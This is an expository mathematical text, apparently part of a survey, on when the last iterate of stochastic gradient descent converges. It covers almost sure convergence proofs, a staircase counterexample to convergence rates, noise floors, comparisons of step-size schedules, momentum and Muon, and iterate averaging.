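When the schedule does not depend on T, the count also limits how many last iterates can have large gradients. For example, with η_t = c/√t and a fixed c, the T-th point of a long run is also the last iterate of a run that stops at T. Under bounded variance, the number of stopping times T up to N with E‖∇f(x_T)‖² > ε is at most of order √N ln N/ε. So for a fixed function and starting point, the expected squared gradient norm is at most ε at almost every stopping time. The exceptional times depend on f and x_1, and a user who knows only L, Δ and σ cannot identify them. The argument does not carry over directly to a constant step size proportional to 1/√T, because changing T then changes the whole run.

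A result about most stopping times in smooth convex optimisation is stronger in this respect. Diakonikolas and Wang conjectured that a broad class of methods that fix their coefficients in advance, without knowing the stopping time N, cannot guarantee a squared gradient norm below order 1/N at any N. Vernimmen and Glineur (2026), in *Can Acceleration in Gradient-Norm Minimization Be Anytime?*, disprove this with a method whose last iterate achieves nearly 1/N² for a set of stopping times whose share tends to 1. The guarantee covers the whole class of functions, so the good stopping times do not depend on which convex function the user is minimising.

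## Convergence of the last iterate as the number of steps grows without limit

If the function and the starting point stay fixed while SGD keeps running, the gradient at the last iterate does tend to zero. Li and Milzarek (2022), in *A Unified Convergence Theorem for Stochastic Optimization Methods*, prove this for every L-smooth function that is bounded below. The step sizes have to satisfy the Robbins–Monro conditions and the noise has to satisfy expected smoothness. Then

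E‖∇f(x_t)‖ → 0, and ‖∇f(x_t)‖ → 0 with probability one.

Their noise condition is no more restrictive than expected smoothness, even though it has no term in ‖∇f(x_t)‖². Since ‖∇f(x)‖² is at most 2L(f(x) − inf f), increasing A makes the term with coefficient B unnecessary.

The classical guarantee covers the best iterate or a randomly chosen one, and its constant step size depends on the number of steps T, so a larger T means a different run. Letting T go to infinity in that guarantee therefore does not show that the last iterate converges.

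*Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Problems* (Jin, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) traces the first almost sure results of this kind to Ljung in 1977, who assumed that the iterates stay bounded, which nobody can check before a run. *Gradient Convergence in Gradient Methods with Errors* (Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, 2000) proved, without this assumption, that with probability one either f(x_t) falls to −∞ or f(x_t) converges to a finite value and ∇f(x_t) tends to zero. The theorem doesn't require f to be bounded below, and it covers descent directions other than the negative gradient.

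Their proof is long, but Orabona found a much shorter one in a 2020 blog post, and Liu and Yuan (2022) reproduce its main lemma in *On Almost Sure Convergence Rates of Stochastic Gradient Methods*. Lei and colleagues proved in 2019 that E‖∇f(x_t)‖ tends to zero when every example's loss is smooth and non-negative, but they obtained almost sure convergence of the gradient only under the PL condition. Li and Milzarek prove convergence both in expectation and almost surely with one argument.

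### The weighted sum of squared gradients is finite

The proof starts from the one-step inequality under expected smoothness. Once the steps are small enough that LBη_t ≤ 1,

E[f(x_{t+1}) − inf f | x_t] ≤ (1 + LAη_t²)(f(x_t) − inf f) − (η_t/2)‖∇f(x_t)‖² + LCη_t²/2.

Under bounded variance, A = 0 and C = σ². The noise from step t onward can then raise f by at most (Lσ²/2)(η_t² + η_{t+1}² + …) on average, which is finite because the squared step sizes have a finite sum. Add this amount to f(x_t) − inf f. The total is never negative, and on average it never rises from one step to the next. Such a quantity is called a non-negative supermartingale, and it converges with probability one, so f(x_t) does too. The density-one rate for SGD already relied on the other fact needed here, that the weighted sum of squared gradients is finite under bounded variance. A 1971 theorem of Robbins and Siegmund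 extends both facts to A > 0, so

Σ η_t‖∇f(x_t)‖² < ∞ with probability one.

The expected value of this sum is finite too.

Since the step sizes have an infinite sum, the gradient norm must drop below every positive level infinitely often. But the finite weighted sum alone does not stop it from rising again. For example, if η_t = 1/t and the gradient norm were 1 at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and 0 at all others, the weighted sum would be only 2.

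### Why the gradient cannot keep returning

L-smoothness rules out such isolated spikes, because the gradient can change only if the iterate moves. Suppose the gradient norm is at least 2ε at infinitely many steps. After each of these steps it must at some point fall to ε or below. Let ℓ be a step at which the norm is at least 2ε, and let u be the next step at which it is at most ε. The norm has changed by at least ε in between, so

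‖x_u − x_ℓ‖ ≥ ε/L.

Without noise, the iterates travel a distance of at most Σ η_t‖∇f(x_t)‖, summed from ℓ to u − 1. The gradient norm exceeds ε throughout this stretch, so the distance is also at most (1/ε) Σ η_t‖∇f(x_t)‖². The stretch therefore contributes at least ε²/L to the weighted sum of squared gradient norms. That sum is finite, so only finitely many such stretches can occur, which contradicts the assumption.

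With noise, the iterate can also move because of the errors ξ_t = g_t − ∇f(x_t). Their accumulated effect up to step t is

W_t = η_1ξ_1 + η_2ξ_2 + … + η_{t−1}ξ_{t−1}.

Each new term has mean zero given the past, so W_t is a martingale. The cross terms in E‖W_t‖² vanish, so under bounded variance E‖W_t‖² ≤ σ² Σ η_t² for every t. A martingale whose mean square stays bounded converges with probability one, so from some step onward the noise between any two steps moves the iterate by less than ε/(2L) in total. The gradient steps must account for the remaining ε/(2L) of movement in each stretch, so each stretch still contributes at least ε²/(2L) to the finite sum. The same argument works under expected smoothness because the expected gap stays bounded, which keeps the noise variance along the run bounded too.

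For the spam filter with η_t = 0.1/t^(3/4), the noise from step 10,000 onward shifts w by only about 0.006 in total, even over an endless run. (This is a bound on the root mean square.)

Orabona's lemma concerns a fixed sequence of non-negative numbers b_t, which here are the gradient norms along a single run. If Σ η_t b_t² is finite, Σ η_t is infinite, and the gradients and a convergent noise series bound how much b_t can change, then b_t tends to zero. The proof needs probability only to show that Σ η_t b_t² is finite and that the noise series converges.

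### Convergence in expectation and in mean square

The proof for E‖∇f(x_t)‖ uses the same two levels but no martingale. Let G² be an upper bound on E‖g_t‖² over the whole run. The expected length of step t is at most η_tG, so the expected distance from x_ℓ to x_u is at most G times the sum of the step sizes in between. Throughout the stretch, E‖∇f(x_t)‖² exceeds ε², so the step sizes there add up to at most (1/ε²) Σ η_t E‖∇f(x_t)‖². By L-smoothness, the expected distance is again at least ε/L. Each stretch therefore contributes at least ε³/(LG) to the sum of η_t E‖∇f(x_t)‖² over the whole run, which is finite, so there can be only finitely many stretches.

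Li and Milzarek state their result for the expected norm, not its square. Under bounded variance the expected square tends to zero as well. To see this, add up the descent lemma along one run and drop the terms that lower f:

f(x_t) − inf f ≤ Δ + |Σ η_s⟨∇f(x_s), ξ_s⟩| + (L/2) Σ η_s²‖g_s‖²,

where both sums run over the steps before t. The first sum is a martingale with bounded mean square, so its largest absolute value over the entire run has a finite mean. The second sum only grows, and its limit has a finite mean. A single random variable with finite mean therefore bounds f(x_t) − inf f at every step, and 2L times this variable bounds ‖∇f(x_t)‖². This excludes rare runs with huge gradients, so almost sure convergence implies E‖∇f(x_t)‖² → 0.

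### Why this does not contradict the impossibility theorem

The gradient norm converges to zero almost surely if and only if, for every ε > 0 and every failure probability Λ > 0, there is a step T_0 such that, with probability at least 1 − Λ, the gradient norm is at most ε at every step after T_0. This T_0 may depend on the function and the starting point. Drori and Shamir's theorem shows that T_0 cannot depend only on L, Δ and σ.

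Even for the spam filter, T_0 can be enormous. If w starts at 10, where the slope is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, and again η_t = 0.1/t^(3/4), then w converges with probability one to the minimum near −0.365. On the way, it crosses the steep part near w = 0.45, where the slope is 0.2, but it takes roughly 10³⁵ steps to get there. A user who stopped after a billion steps would see a tiny gradient, as the theorem leads one to expect, even though the run had not yet reached its largest slope.

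### A staircase that rules out every rate

T_0 may depend on the function, but no rate such as ‖∇f(x_t)‖ ≤ K/t^0.01 holds for all smooth functions bounded below, even when the constant K depends on f and x_1. Replacing t^0.01 with something that grows more slowly does not help. The counterexample is a function of one variable whose graph is a descending staircase.

Fix a Robbins–Monro schedule with steps of at most 1. Let f decrease from left to right, with drops separated by gently sloping treads.

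- On the j-th drop, the steepness rises steadily to 1/j over a distance of 1/j and then falls back over the same distance. The drop lowers f by about 1/j².
- The tread after the j-th drop has length 1 and a constant steepness θ_j > 0, which is at most 2^(−j).

The run starts at the steepest point of the first drop, and the steepness stays at 1 to the left of that point. The slope changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, so f is 1-smooth. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is about 1.64 and the treads add at most 1, so Δ is less than 3.

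Exact gradient descent moves right at every step. The steepness has a positive minimum on any bounded stretch and the step sizes have an infinite sum, so the iterates eventually pass every drop. They cannot jump over the j-th drop, because the part with steepness at least 1/(2j) is 1/j wide and a step from just before it is shorter than 1/(2j). At least one iterate on the j-th drop therefore has a gradient of magnitude at least 1/(2j).

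Crossing a tread of steepness θ takes step sizes that add up to about 1/θ, so a flat enough tread can delay the next drop for as long as we like. With η_t = t^(−3/4), the first N step sizes add up to about 4N^(1/4). The run then stays on a tread of steepness 0.001 until about step 4 × 10⁹, while f falls by only 0.001. If the steepness is 0.0001, it stays there until about step 4 × 10¹³.

Let r(t) be any proposed rate that tends to zero, such as 1/ln ln t. If the treads are flat enough, the run reaches the j-th drop only after r(t) has fallen permanently below 1/(2j²), and some iterate on that drop has a gradient norm at least j times r(t). This happens for every j, so no constant K satisfies ‖∇f(x_t)‖ ≤ K·r(t) for all t. The gradient still tends to zero because the drops become less steep.

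This negative result is stronger than Drori and Shamir's in one respect, since it holds even when the constant can depend on the function and the starting point. Li and Tan's function with widely spaced bumps works in the same way, but it rules out only rates that are negative powers of t. The staircase rules out any rate chosen in advance, provided its treads are made flat enough.

Adding noise does not restore a convergence rate. With Robbins–Monro steps and bounded variance, the accumulated noise converges, so it shifts the iterates by a finite amount in total and by very little at late steps. If the j-th tread has length j and is flat enough that the total descent stays finite and the next drop comes very late, then from some drop onward, noise can neither carry the iterates across a whole tread nor make them jump over a drop.

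### Rates for the best iterate

The best iterate does have an almost sure rate, which follows from the finite weighted sum in two lines. Let m_t be the smallest squared gradient norm up to step t. It never increases, so for any earlier step s,

m_t (η_s + … + η_t) ≤ η_s m_s + … + η_t m_t ≤ Σ η_i‖∇f(x_i)‖²,

where the last sum runs over all steps i ≥ s. This tail can be made as small as desired by taking s large. Hence m_t shrinks faster than 1/(η_1 + … + η_t). For η_t = c/t^a with 1/2 < a < 1, the rate is o(t^(−(1−a))), which means that m_t divided by t^(−(1−a)) tends to zero. As a approaches 1/2, this approaches the classical t^(−1/2).

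Sebbouh and colleagues proved this rate under expected smoothness, and Liu and Yuan gave a simpler proof. Both proofs track a weighted average of the squared gradient norms instead of the minimum. They also require Σ η_t/(η_1 + … + η_{t−1}) to be infinite, which holds whenever Σ η_t is infinite. Under strong growth, where the noise vanishes with the gradient, a small constant step makes Σ‖∇f(x_t)‖² finite. The smallest squared gradient norm in the first t steps is then o(1/t), and the gradient at the last iterate also tends to zero.

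The two-line argument works only if m_t never increases, so it does not apply to the gradient norm at the last iterate, which can increase. On the staircase, once a run has crossed a tread of steepness 0.001, its smallest squared slope so far stays at or below 0.000001, but the next drop can bring the slope at the last iterate back to 0.1 or more.

### Larger steps and faster-growing gradients

The schedule c/√t narrowly fails the Robbins–Monro conditions. Under bounded variance alone, almost sure convergence can then fail even on f(x) = x²/2. Let the noise ξ_t be 1/η_t or −1/η_t, each with probability η_t²/2, and 0 otherwise, independently at each step. Its variance is 1, and at step t it moves the iterate by 1 with probability c²/t. These probabilities have an infinite sum, so with probability one there are infinitely many jumps of length 1, and x_t cannot converge to the minimum. The jumps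 become rarer, though, so E x_t² still tends to zero.

Excluding such rare, large noise values allows larger steps. Jin and colleagues replace the second Robbins–Monro condition with Σ η_t^p < ∞ for some p > 2, with non-increasing steps. This permits steps of c/t^q for any q > 1/p, including c/√t. They also require the p-th moment of the stochastic gradient to be bounded wherever f is below a certain value, and its (2p − 2)-th moment to be bounded where f is close to its value at some stationary point. In the example above, the p-th moment of the noise is η_t^(2−p), which grows without bound.

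They also require f to have as many derivatives as it has variables, to tend to infinity in every direction, and not to take arbitrarily large values at points where its gradient is small. These conditions compensate for the accumulated noise, which may no longer converge. With η_t = c/√t, the variance of this noise can grow like ln t, so if f flattened out far away, the noise could keep the iterates wandering.

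Jin and colleagues' proof counts how often f(x_t) crosses a band of values, instead of counting crossings of the gradient norm. By Sard's theorem, the values that f takes at stationary points form a set of measure zero, so any interval of values contains a smaller band with no such value. The points where f lies in this band form a bounded set, and on it the gradient norm is at least some positive number. The gradient therefore pushes f down through the band, and only unusually large noise can push it back up. They show that the expected number of upward crossings is finite, so f(x_t) converges to its value at a stationary point. With the stronger moment condition, the gradient also tends to zero, both almost surely and in mean square.

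The closest predecessor to their work is *On the Almost Sure Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Problems* (Mertikopoulos, Hallak and colleagues, 2020), which also covers a broad range of step sizes. According to Jin and colleagues, it additionally assumes that the gradient of f is bounded everywhere. This assumption excludes squared losses, such as the one used in least-squares regression.

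*Taming stochastic gradient descent* (Apidopoulos, Lytras and Mertikopoulos, 2026) studies almost sure convergence under (L_0, L_1)-smoothness, a weaker assumption than L-smoothness in which the bound on the curvature grows with the gradient norm. Gradients may then grow exponentially with distance, whereas on an L-smooth function they grow at most linearly.

### Momentum, reshuffling and Muon

The same proof covers SGD with momentum. In the heavy-ball method, each step adds a fraction β of the previous movement:

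x_{t+1} = x_t − η_t g_t + β(x_t − x_{t−1}).

For SGD with momentum parameter β, the shifted point z_t = x_t + β(x_t − x_{t−1})/(1 − β) satisfies z_{t+1} = z_t − η_t g_t/(1 − β). This is an SGD step from z_t, except that the gradient is evaluated at x_t. Liu and Yuan show that the distance between the two points tends to zero and that the resulting errors form a convergent series. Under expected smoothness and Robbins–Monro steps, the gradient at the last iterate then tends to zero almost surely for any fixed β below 1. They prove the same for Nesterov's variant of momentum.

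Random reshuffling allows larger steps than independent sampling. Li and Milzarek prove that the full gradient at the end of each epoch tends to zero, both in expectation and almost surely, if every example's loss is L-smooth and bounded below, Σ η_t = ∞, and Σ η_t³ < ∞, where t now counts epochs. These conditions allow steps of c/t^a for any 1/3 < a ≤ 1, including c/√t. Every example appears exactly once per epoch, so the sampling errors would cancel exactly if the iterate stood still. Because the iterate moves by order η_t within the epoch, some error remains, but its effect on f is of order η_t³ per epoch instead of η_t².

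Muon's convergence depends on details that do not matter for SGD. Muon divides its averaged gradient by the sum of that average's norm and a small constant before applying its matrix iteration. Li and Tan show that without the constant, Muon can alternate forever between two points when minimizing f(x) = x²/2, even with exact gradients. With the constant, exact gradients and a small enough fixed learning rate, the squared gradient norms have a finite sum, so the gradient at the last iterate tends to zero.

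With noisy gradients, decreasing the learning rate may not be enough to make Muon converge. Its transformation is nonlinear, so zero-mean gradient noise can produce errors in the update that don't average to zero and so don't cancel over time. Li and Tan cite an example with skewed data in which Muon with fixed momentum fails to converge despite a decreasing learning rate. They instead average gradients over longer and longer windows to remove most of the noise before the transformation. With a learning rate proportional to t^(−p) and a momentum coefficient of 1 − α/t^q, they prove almost sure and mean-square convergence of the gradient when 3/4 < p ≤ 1 and 2 − 2p < q < 2p − 1. For example, p = 0.9 and q = 0.6 satisfy these conditions.

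### A vanishing gradient without a limit point

None of these gradient results implies that x_t itself converges. With Robbins–Monro steps, the noise contributes only a finite displacement, so whether x_t converges depends on Σ η_t∇f(x_t). The proof bounds Σ η_t‖∇f(x_t)‖², but Σ η_t‖∇f(x_t)‖ can still be infinite. This is why the iterates diverge on the logistic loss ln(1 + e^−x). When the step sizes add up to a large S, the iterate is near ln S and the slope is near 1/S. The sum of the squared slopes, weighted by the step sizes, is then finite, but the weighted sum of the slopes is infinite. The staircase behaves in the same way, and in both cases f(x_t) converges although x_t does not.

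A run can also stay bounded without converging to a point. This can happen on a function of two variables with a groove that spirals towards a circle while its floor drops more and more slowly. A run that follows the groove keeps circling, even though the gradient tends to zero.

If the iterates stay bounded and the stationary points are isolated, the iterates converge. The step lengths η_t‖g_t‖ tend to zero, so the limit points of the iterates form a connected set. Every limit point is stationary, and a connected set of isolated points contains only one point. The limit can differ from run to run and need not be a minimum.

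A rate is again possible near local minima where the Hessian is positive definite, meaning that f curves upward in every direction. Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove that SGD with steps of order 1/t^p converges to such minima at rate O(1/t^p). The staircase has no such minimum, and the rate does not limit how long a run takes to come close to one.

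## How the step-size schedule affects the last iterate

The gradient at x_T can be large because noise keeps the iterate moving even near a minimum, though smaller steps reduce this movement. It can also be large because the shape of f puts x_T on a steep stretch, even when the gradients are exact. By Drori and Shamir's theorem, no schedule fixed in advance rules this out.

### The noise floor on a quadratic

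Let f(x) = λx²/2, and suppose the noise ξ_t is independent from step to step, with variance exactly σ². With a constant step size η, SGD becomes

x_{t+1} = (1 − ηλ)x_t − ηξ_t.

Each step shrinks the old error and adds fresh noise. The two are independent, so

E x_{t+1}² = (1 − ηλ)² E x_t² + η²σ².

If 0 < ηλ < 2, E x_t² converges to the value that this equation leaves unchanged, which is ησ²/(λ(2 − ηλ)). The gradient is λx, so the expected squared gradient settles at

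λησ²/(2 − ηλ).

With L = λ = σ = 1 and η = 0.1, this is about 0.053, while the noise floor in the classical bound, Lησ², is 0.1. The classical floor is larger because its derivation replaces the factor 1 − Lη/2 with 1/2. Without that simplification, the floor is Lησ²/(2 − Lη), which the quadratic with λ = L attains.

Cutting η from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the floor from 0.053 to 0.005, and the run gets 99% of the way to the new floor in about 230 steps. However, smaller steps slow the descent. On a gentle slope, the distance SGD travels is proportional to the sum of the step sizes, so a good schedule should have a large sum and still end with little noise. The table compares several schedules on the quadratic with λ = σ = 1 and T = 10,000.

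| Schedule | Sum of step sizes | Expected squared gradient at x_T |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.053 |
| Constant, 0.1/√T = 0.001 | 10 | 0.0005 |
| 0.1/√t | 20 | 0.0005 |
| Step decay: 0.1 for half the run, then 0.01 and 0.001 for a quarter each | 528 | 0.0005 |
| Linear decay from 0.1 to 0 | 500 | 0.0014 |
| Cosine decay from 0.1 to 0 | 500 | 0.0008 |

(Cosine decay sets η_t = (η_0/2)(1 + cos(πt/T)), which falls slowly at first, faster in the middle and slowly again at the end.)

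The step sizes in step decay, linear decay and cosine decay add up to about half the total for the constant step of 0.1, but these schedules end with a squared gradient norm at least 35 times smaller. The last iterate improves because the effect of old noise fades when SGD runs on a quadratic, so by the end only the noise from the recent, small steps matters.

### Decay can lengthen a bad ending

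On Drori and Shamir's S-shaped function s, the bad starting point is near 0.975 for 0.1/√t and near 0.999 for the cosine schedule.

Decay also makes a run that ends on the steep part stay there longer. With exact gradients and a constant step size of 0.1, crossing the stretch where the slope is at least 1/2 takes about 12 steps. At the end of the cosine schedule, the steps are so small that the crossing takes about 1,150, so for some starting point, the slope is at least 1/2 throughout more than the last tenth of the run. If the cosine schedule starts at 0.01 instead of 0.1, the crossing takes about 2,500 steps, a quarter of the run.

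The guarantee for the final stretch of iterates needs more steps when the step size decays. A constant gradient norm near the end of such a run also doesn't show that the run has reached a stationary point, since the iterate may have stopped moving only because the steps became so small.

### Where constant steps lead in the long run

With a constant step size, SGD on a nonconvex function does not converge to a point, but the distribution of x_t may converge. Suppose that E‖∇f(x_t)‖² has a limit. The average of these numbers over the run then has the same limit, and the classical bound on the average tends to Lησ² as T grows, so

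lim E‖∇f(x_t)‖² ≤ Lησ².

After enough steps, the last iterate then satisfies the classical bound for a randomly chosen iterate. The bound does not give the number of steps required.

In *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?*, Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024) describe how often the iterates visit each region in the long run. They assume that f is L-smooth and twice differentiable, tends to infinity in every direction, and has stationary points that form finitely many connected pieces. The noise must have light tails and positive variance in every direction, and far from the origin the gradient must be large compared with the noise. The spam filter does not meet these assumptions because its loss levels off, but adding a small multiple of w² to the loss fixes this.

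Their results concern invariant distributions, which one step of SGD leaves unchanged. For small η, such a distribution puts all but a fraction e^(−c/η) of its mass near stationary points, where c > 0 depends on how "near" is defined. This is compatible with a noise floor proportional to η, since the iterates still jitter around within each neighbourhood. The mass near the i-th piece is roughly proportional to

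exp(−E_i/η),

where Azizian and colleagues call E_i the energy of the piece. Statistical physics uses the same formula, the Boltzmann–Gibbs distribution, for a system at temperature η. For every saddle or local maximum, some local minimum has lower energy, so SGD visits that minimum exponentially more often.

The energies depend on the action of each path, which measures how far the path departs from steepest descent, relative to the noise. A path that follows steepest descent exactly has zero action. SGD follows a path of action B with probability about e^(−B/η), so a small step size makes climbs very rare. The energy E_i is the smallest total action of a network of paths that leads from all the other pieces to the i-th one. For Gaussian noise with variance v in every direction, E_i equals 2f_i/v up to a common constant, where f_i is the value of f on the piece. If two minima differ in height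 by 0.1 and v = 1, SGD visits the lower one about 7 times as often when η = 0.1, and about 500 million times as often when η = 0.01.

However, SGD can spend most of its time near a minimum that isn't the lowest. *The long-run behaviour of SGD on nonconvex functions* (Malick, 2026) gives an example with two minima and different amounts of noise around them. Suppose the global minimum lies 2 below the barrier between them, with noise variance 4 in its basin, and the other minimum lies 1 below the barrier, with variance 1. The difficulty of escaping a basin, measured as twice the barrier height divided by the noise variance, is 2 × 2/4 = 1 for the global minimum and 2 × 1/1 = 2 for the other. With step size η = 0.1, SGD spends about e^10 ≈ 22,000 times as long in the shallower basin.

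### How long the long run takes

SGD with step size η can take a time exponential in 1/η to reach this long-run behaviour. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025), in *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes*, prove that the expected number of steps to get close to a global minimum is about exp(E/η), with matching upper and lower bounds on the exponent. Halving the step size therefore roughly squares the time. The constant E depends on f, the noise and the starting point. It is zero for every starting point if and only if every local minimum is global, and the time then grows more slowly than exponentially in 1/η.

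E can depend on traps away from the most direct route to the global minimum. In the paper's example, a modified three-hump camel test function, the run starts near the middle of three minima and has to reach the global minimum on one side. With positive probability it first falls into a deeper trap on the other side, and the long wait there dominates the average time to reach the global minimum. The paper reports 500 SGD runs for each of several step sizes. The logarithm of the time grew linearly with 1/η, and a line with the predicted slope fitted the data with an R² of 0.97.

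SGD can stay near a suboptimal local minimum for a long time and still have a small gradient. With step size η and curvature λ, a run reaches the basin's noise floor in roughly 1/(ηλ) steps, long before it escapes. The floor is higher in sharper basins, so E‖∇f(x_t)‖² can still change much later, as runs move from one basin to another.

### What different schedules guarantee

For nonconvex functions, the known bounds for common schedules all apply to a random or best iterate. The table below lists these bounds on the expected squared gradient norm, up to constants, assuming bounded variance.

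| Schedule | Rate | Probability of returning x_t | Further requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, of order 1/√T | 1/√T | Uniform | T known |
| c/√t | ln T/√T | Proportional to η_t | None |
| c/√t | 1/√T | Proportional to 1/η_t | f bounded above |
| c/t^α with 1/2 < α < 1 | 1/T^(1−α) | Proportional to η_t | None |
| Step decay | ln T/√T | Proportional to 1/η_t | T known, f bounded above |
| Linear or cosine decay to zero | 1/√T | Proportional to η_t | T known, initial step of order 1/√T |

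When the step size is c/t^α with α < 1/2, the rate for the last iterate is T^(−α), which improves as α approaches 1/2. When 1/2 < α ≤ 1, the gradient at the last iterate also tends to zero, but the staircase example shows that no rate holds in general.

The rows with probabilities proportional to η_t follow from Ghadimi and Lan's argument, which for steps of at most 1/L gives the bound (2Δ + Lσ² Σ η_t²)/Σ η_t. For linear decay from η_0, the step sizes add up to about η_0T/2 and their squares to about η_0²T/3, so the bound is

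4Δ/(η_0T) + (2/3)Lη_0σ².

The factor of 2/3 in the noise term for linear decay becomes 3/4 for cosine decay. With the best η_0, the bounds for linear and cosine decay are about 15% and 22% larger than the bound for a constant step size. In the classical theory, decaying the step size to zero is therefore slightly worse than keeping it constant.

Li, Zhuang and Orabona (2020), in *A Second look at Exponential and Cosine Step Sizes*, prove the 1/√T rate for cosine decay. For exponential decay, where η_t shrinks by a constant factor at every step, they prove the same rate with an extra factor of ln T. They allow the noise variance to grow with the squared gradient norm. If the noise vanishes wherever the gradient does, both schedules can start with a step size that does not depend on T, and the rate improves to 1/T, again with an extra logarithmic factor for exponential decay.

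Decaying the step size greatly reduced the final training loss in experiments with a 20-layer residual network. The network was trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos, using SGD with Nesterov momentum. The average final loss over five runs was 0.22 with a constant step size, 0.067 with steps of order 1/√t and 0.011 with cosine decay.

### The random index favours the wrong end

The classical bound doesn't capture this benefit because it applies to a randomly chosen iterate, which is more likely to come from early in the run, while practitioners keep an iterate from the end. With linear decay, the chosen iterate has a 75% chance of coming from the first half of the run and a 0.25% chance of coming from the last 5%. With cosine decay, these probabilities are 82% and 0.02%.

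On the quadratic, the cosine schedule from 0.1 gives an expected squared gradient of about 0.04 at the classical random iterate and 0.0008 at the last one. The value at the last iterate is about 50 times smaller because the random iterate usually comes from before the noise has died down.

Wang, Magnússon and Johansson (2021), in *On the Convergence of Step Decay Step-Size for Stochastic Optimization*, instead choose the index with probability proportional to 1/η_t. In an example with 100 steps, where each step size is 10% smaller than the one before, their rule picks one of the last ten iterates 65% of the time, while the classical rule picks one of the first ten with the same probability.

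To prove a bound for this output, divide the one-step inequality by η_t² before adding:

E‖∇f(x_t)‖²/(2η_t) ≤ (E f(x_t) − E f(x_{t+1}))/η_t² + Lσ²/2.

The function values no longer cancel in pairs, because later differences have larger weights. If f never exceeds inf f + M, though, the weighted differences add up to at most M/η_T², so

Σ E‖∇f(x_t)‖²/η_t ≤ 2M/η_T² + Lσ²T.

For η_t = c/√t, dividing by Σ 1/η_t gives a bound of (3M/c + 3Lσ²c/2)/√T, without the usual factor of ln T.

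For step decay, Wang and colleagues divide the step size by a constant α > 1 after every 2T/log_α T iterations, so that the step size in the last phase is of order 1/√T. The initial step size can be as large as 1/L, which is closer to what is used in practice than an initial step size of order 1/√T.

The drawback is that f must be bounded above. The spam filter meets this condition because its loss never exceeds 1, but least-squares regression does not. The proof requires only that E f(x_t) stay below inf f + M throughout the run, but smoothness and bounded variance do not guarantee even this when the early steps are large.

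The new rule also gives little information about x_T itself. With α = 2 and T = 16,384, there are seven phases, and the last one receives half of the probability. That phase has about 2,340 steps, so the chance of drawing the last iterate is only about 1 in 4,600. Wang and colleagues also drew 6,000 iterates by this rule from a run on handwritten digits and found that their losses were usually close to the last iterate's loss. This supports their rule as a description of practice, but the experiment measured losses, not gradients.

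### Decay and global optimisation

*Learning Rate Decay Can Exponentially Accelerate SGD for Global Optimization* (Ozgul, Herman and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee for the end of a run with decaying step sizes on a special class of nonconvex functions. On these functions, SGD with decaying steps can find a nearly global minimum in polynomial time, while small fixed steps take exponential time.

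The functions considered here are, after a rotation, sums of functions of separate blocks of coordinates, with a fixed limit on the size of each block. Each block's function may have several minima, separated by barriers whose height does not grow with the dimension d. The noise is Gaussian with variance 1 in every coordinate. The target is a point x with f(x) − inf f ≤ ε, which for an L-smooth function implies ‖∇f(x)‖² ≤ 2Lε.

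For example, one of their test functions is the sum over all coordinates of

(x_i² − 1)² + 0.3x_i.

Each coordinate has its global minimum near −1.04 and a second minimum near 0.96, which is about 0.72 below the barrier between them. By the formula for Gaussian noise, escaping from the second minimum takes about exp(1.43/η) steps, ignoring smaller factors. That is about 1.7 million steps for η = 0.1 and about 10^62 for η = 0.01. The coordinates move at the same time, so with η fixed at 0.1 the escape time is not exponential in d.

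A run at η = 0.1 cannot settle close to the minimum, however, because the noise in every coordinate adds to f. With d = 400, the total increase is about 18. With a fixed step size, reducing this excess to ε requires η of order ε/d, which makes the escape time exponential in d. Starting with large steps and shrinking them slowly avoids this problem because the coordinates cross their barriers while η is large, and the noise then decreases as η shrinks.

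The main theorem shows that, for some functions in the class, SGD with any fixed step size of order at most ε/d needs an expected number of steps exponential in d to reach the target. It also shows that a schedule that starts at a constant independent of d and decreases by equal amounts to order ε²/d reaches the target with probability at least 2/3 in a number of steps polynomial in d and 1/ε. SGD does not need the rotation or the blocks as input. The proof tracks the distribution of the iterate to the end of the schedule, so the result applies to the last iterate.

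The proof compares each phase of the schedule with Langevin diffusion, a continuous-time process that also combines descent with Gaussian noise. At a small step size, the diffusion converges very slowly from a bad start. But the previous phase leaves nearly the right share of the probability in each basin, and from there convergence is fast. Ozgul and colleagues assume that one step of SGD contracts towards its long-run distribution at a rate comparable to that of the diffusion. This "spectral transfer" condition is a substantial assumption, which the theorem needs in addition to the block structure.

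The lower bound compares decay only with small fixed steps, so it does not rule out every larger fixed step size. The result does not contradict Drori and Shamir's theorem, whose noisy construction relies on a coordinate with almost no noise. Here every coordinate has noise of variance 1, and the functions grow quadratically far from their minimum, so they have no flat ends like those of s.

The experiments started near the wrong minimum and stopped as soon as every coordinate was within 0.5 of the global minimum. With fixed steps, the time this took grew roughly exponentially with the dimension. With decaying steps, the example above with d = 400 took a median of about 8 million updates, and a version with coupled neighbouring coordinates, which the theorem does not cover, took about 53,000. These times do not measure how accurate the last iterate would be at the end of a predetermined schedule.

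### Averaging in place of decay

Averaging the iterates reduces noise without shrinking the steps. An exponential moving average (EMA) leaves the SGD run unchanged and outputs a smoothed point a_t, with

a_t = βa_{t−1} + (1 − β)x_t

for some β just below 1. On the quadratic, *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* derives that EMA multiplies the long-run variance by

(1 − β)(1 + βb)/((1 + β)(1 − βb)), where b = 1 − ηλ.

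With λ = 1, η = 0.1 and β = 0.999, this factor is about 0.009. EMA then lowers the expected squared gradient from 0.053 to 0.0005, the same level that step decay reaches, while the SGD step size stays at 0.1.

On other functions, averaging can leave a bias. For f(x) = x²/2 + a(sin x − x) with 0 < a < 1, the minimum is at 0, but the curvature is lower just to the right of it than just to the left. SGD therefore strays further to the right, and its long-run mean is positive. With a = 1/2, σ = 1 and η = 0.1, the mean is about 0.013, and averaging more iterates does not remove this error. If a run moves between basins, the average may lie on the slope between them.

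Schedule-free methods average over a window that keeps growing. They maintain a fast point z_t, an average x_t and a mixture y_t = (1 − β)z_t + βx_t, at which they evaluate the stochastic gradient g_t. In the SGD version, z_{t+1} = z_t − γg_t, and x_{t+1} is the running average of the fast points. Users usually set β to 0.9 or 0.98, keep γ constant after a short warm-up, and take the average x_T as the output. On the quadratic, the expected squared gradient at x_T falls like 1/T without any step-size decay.

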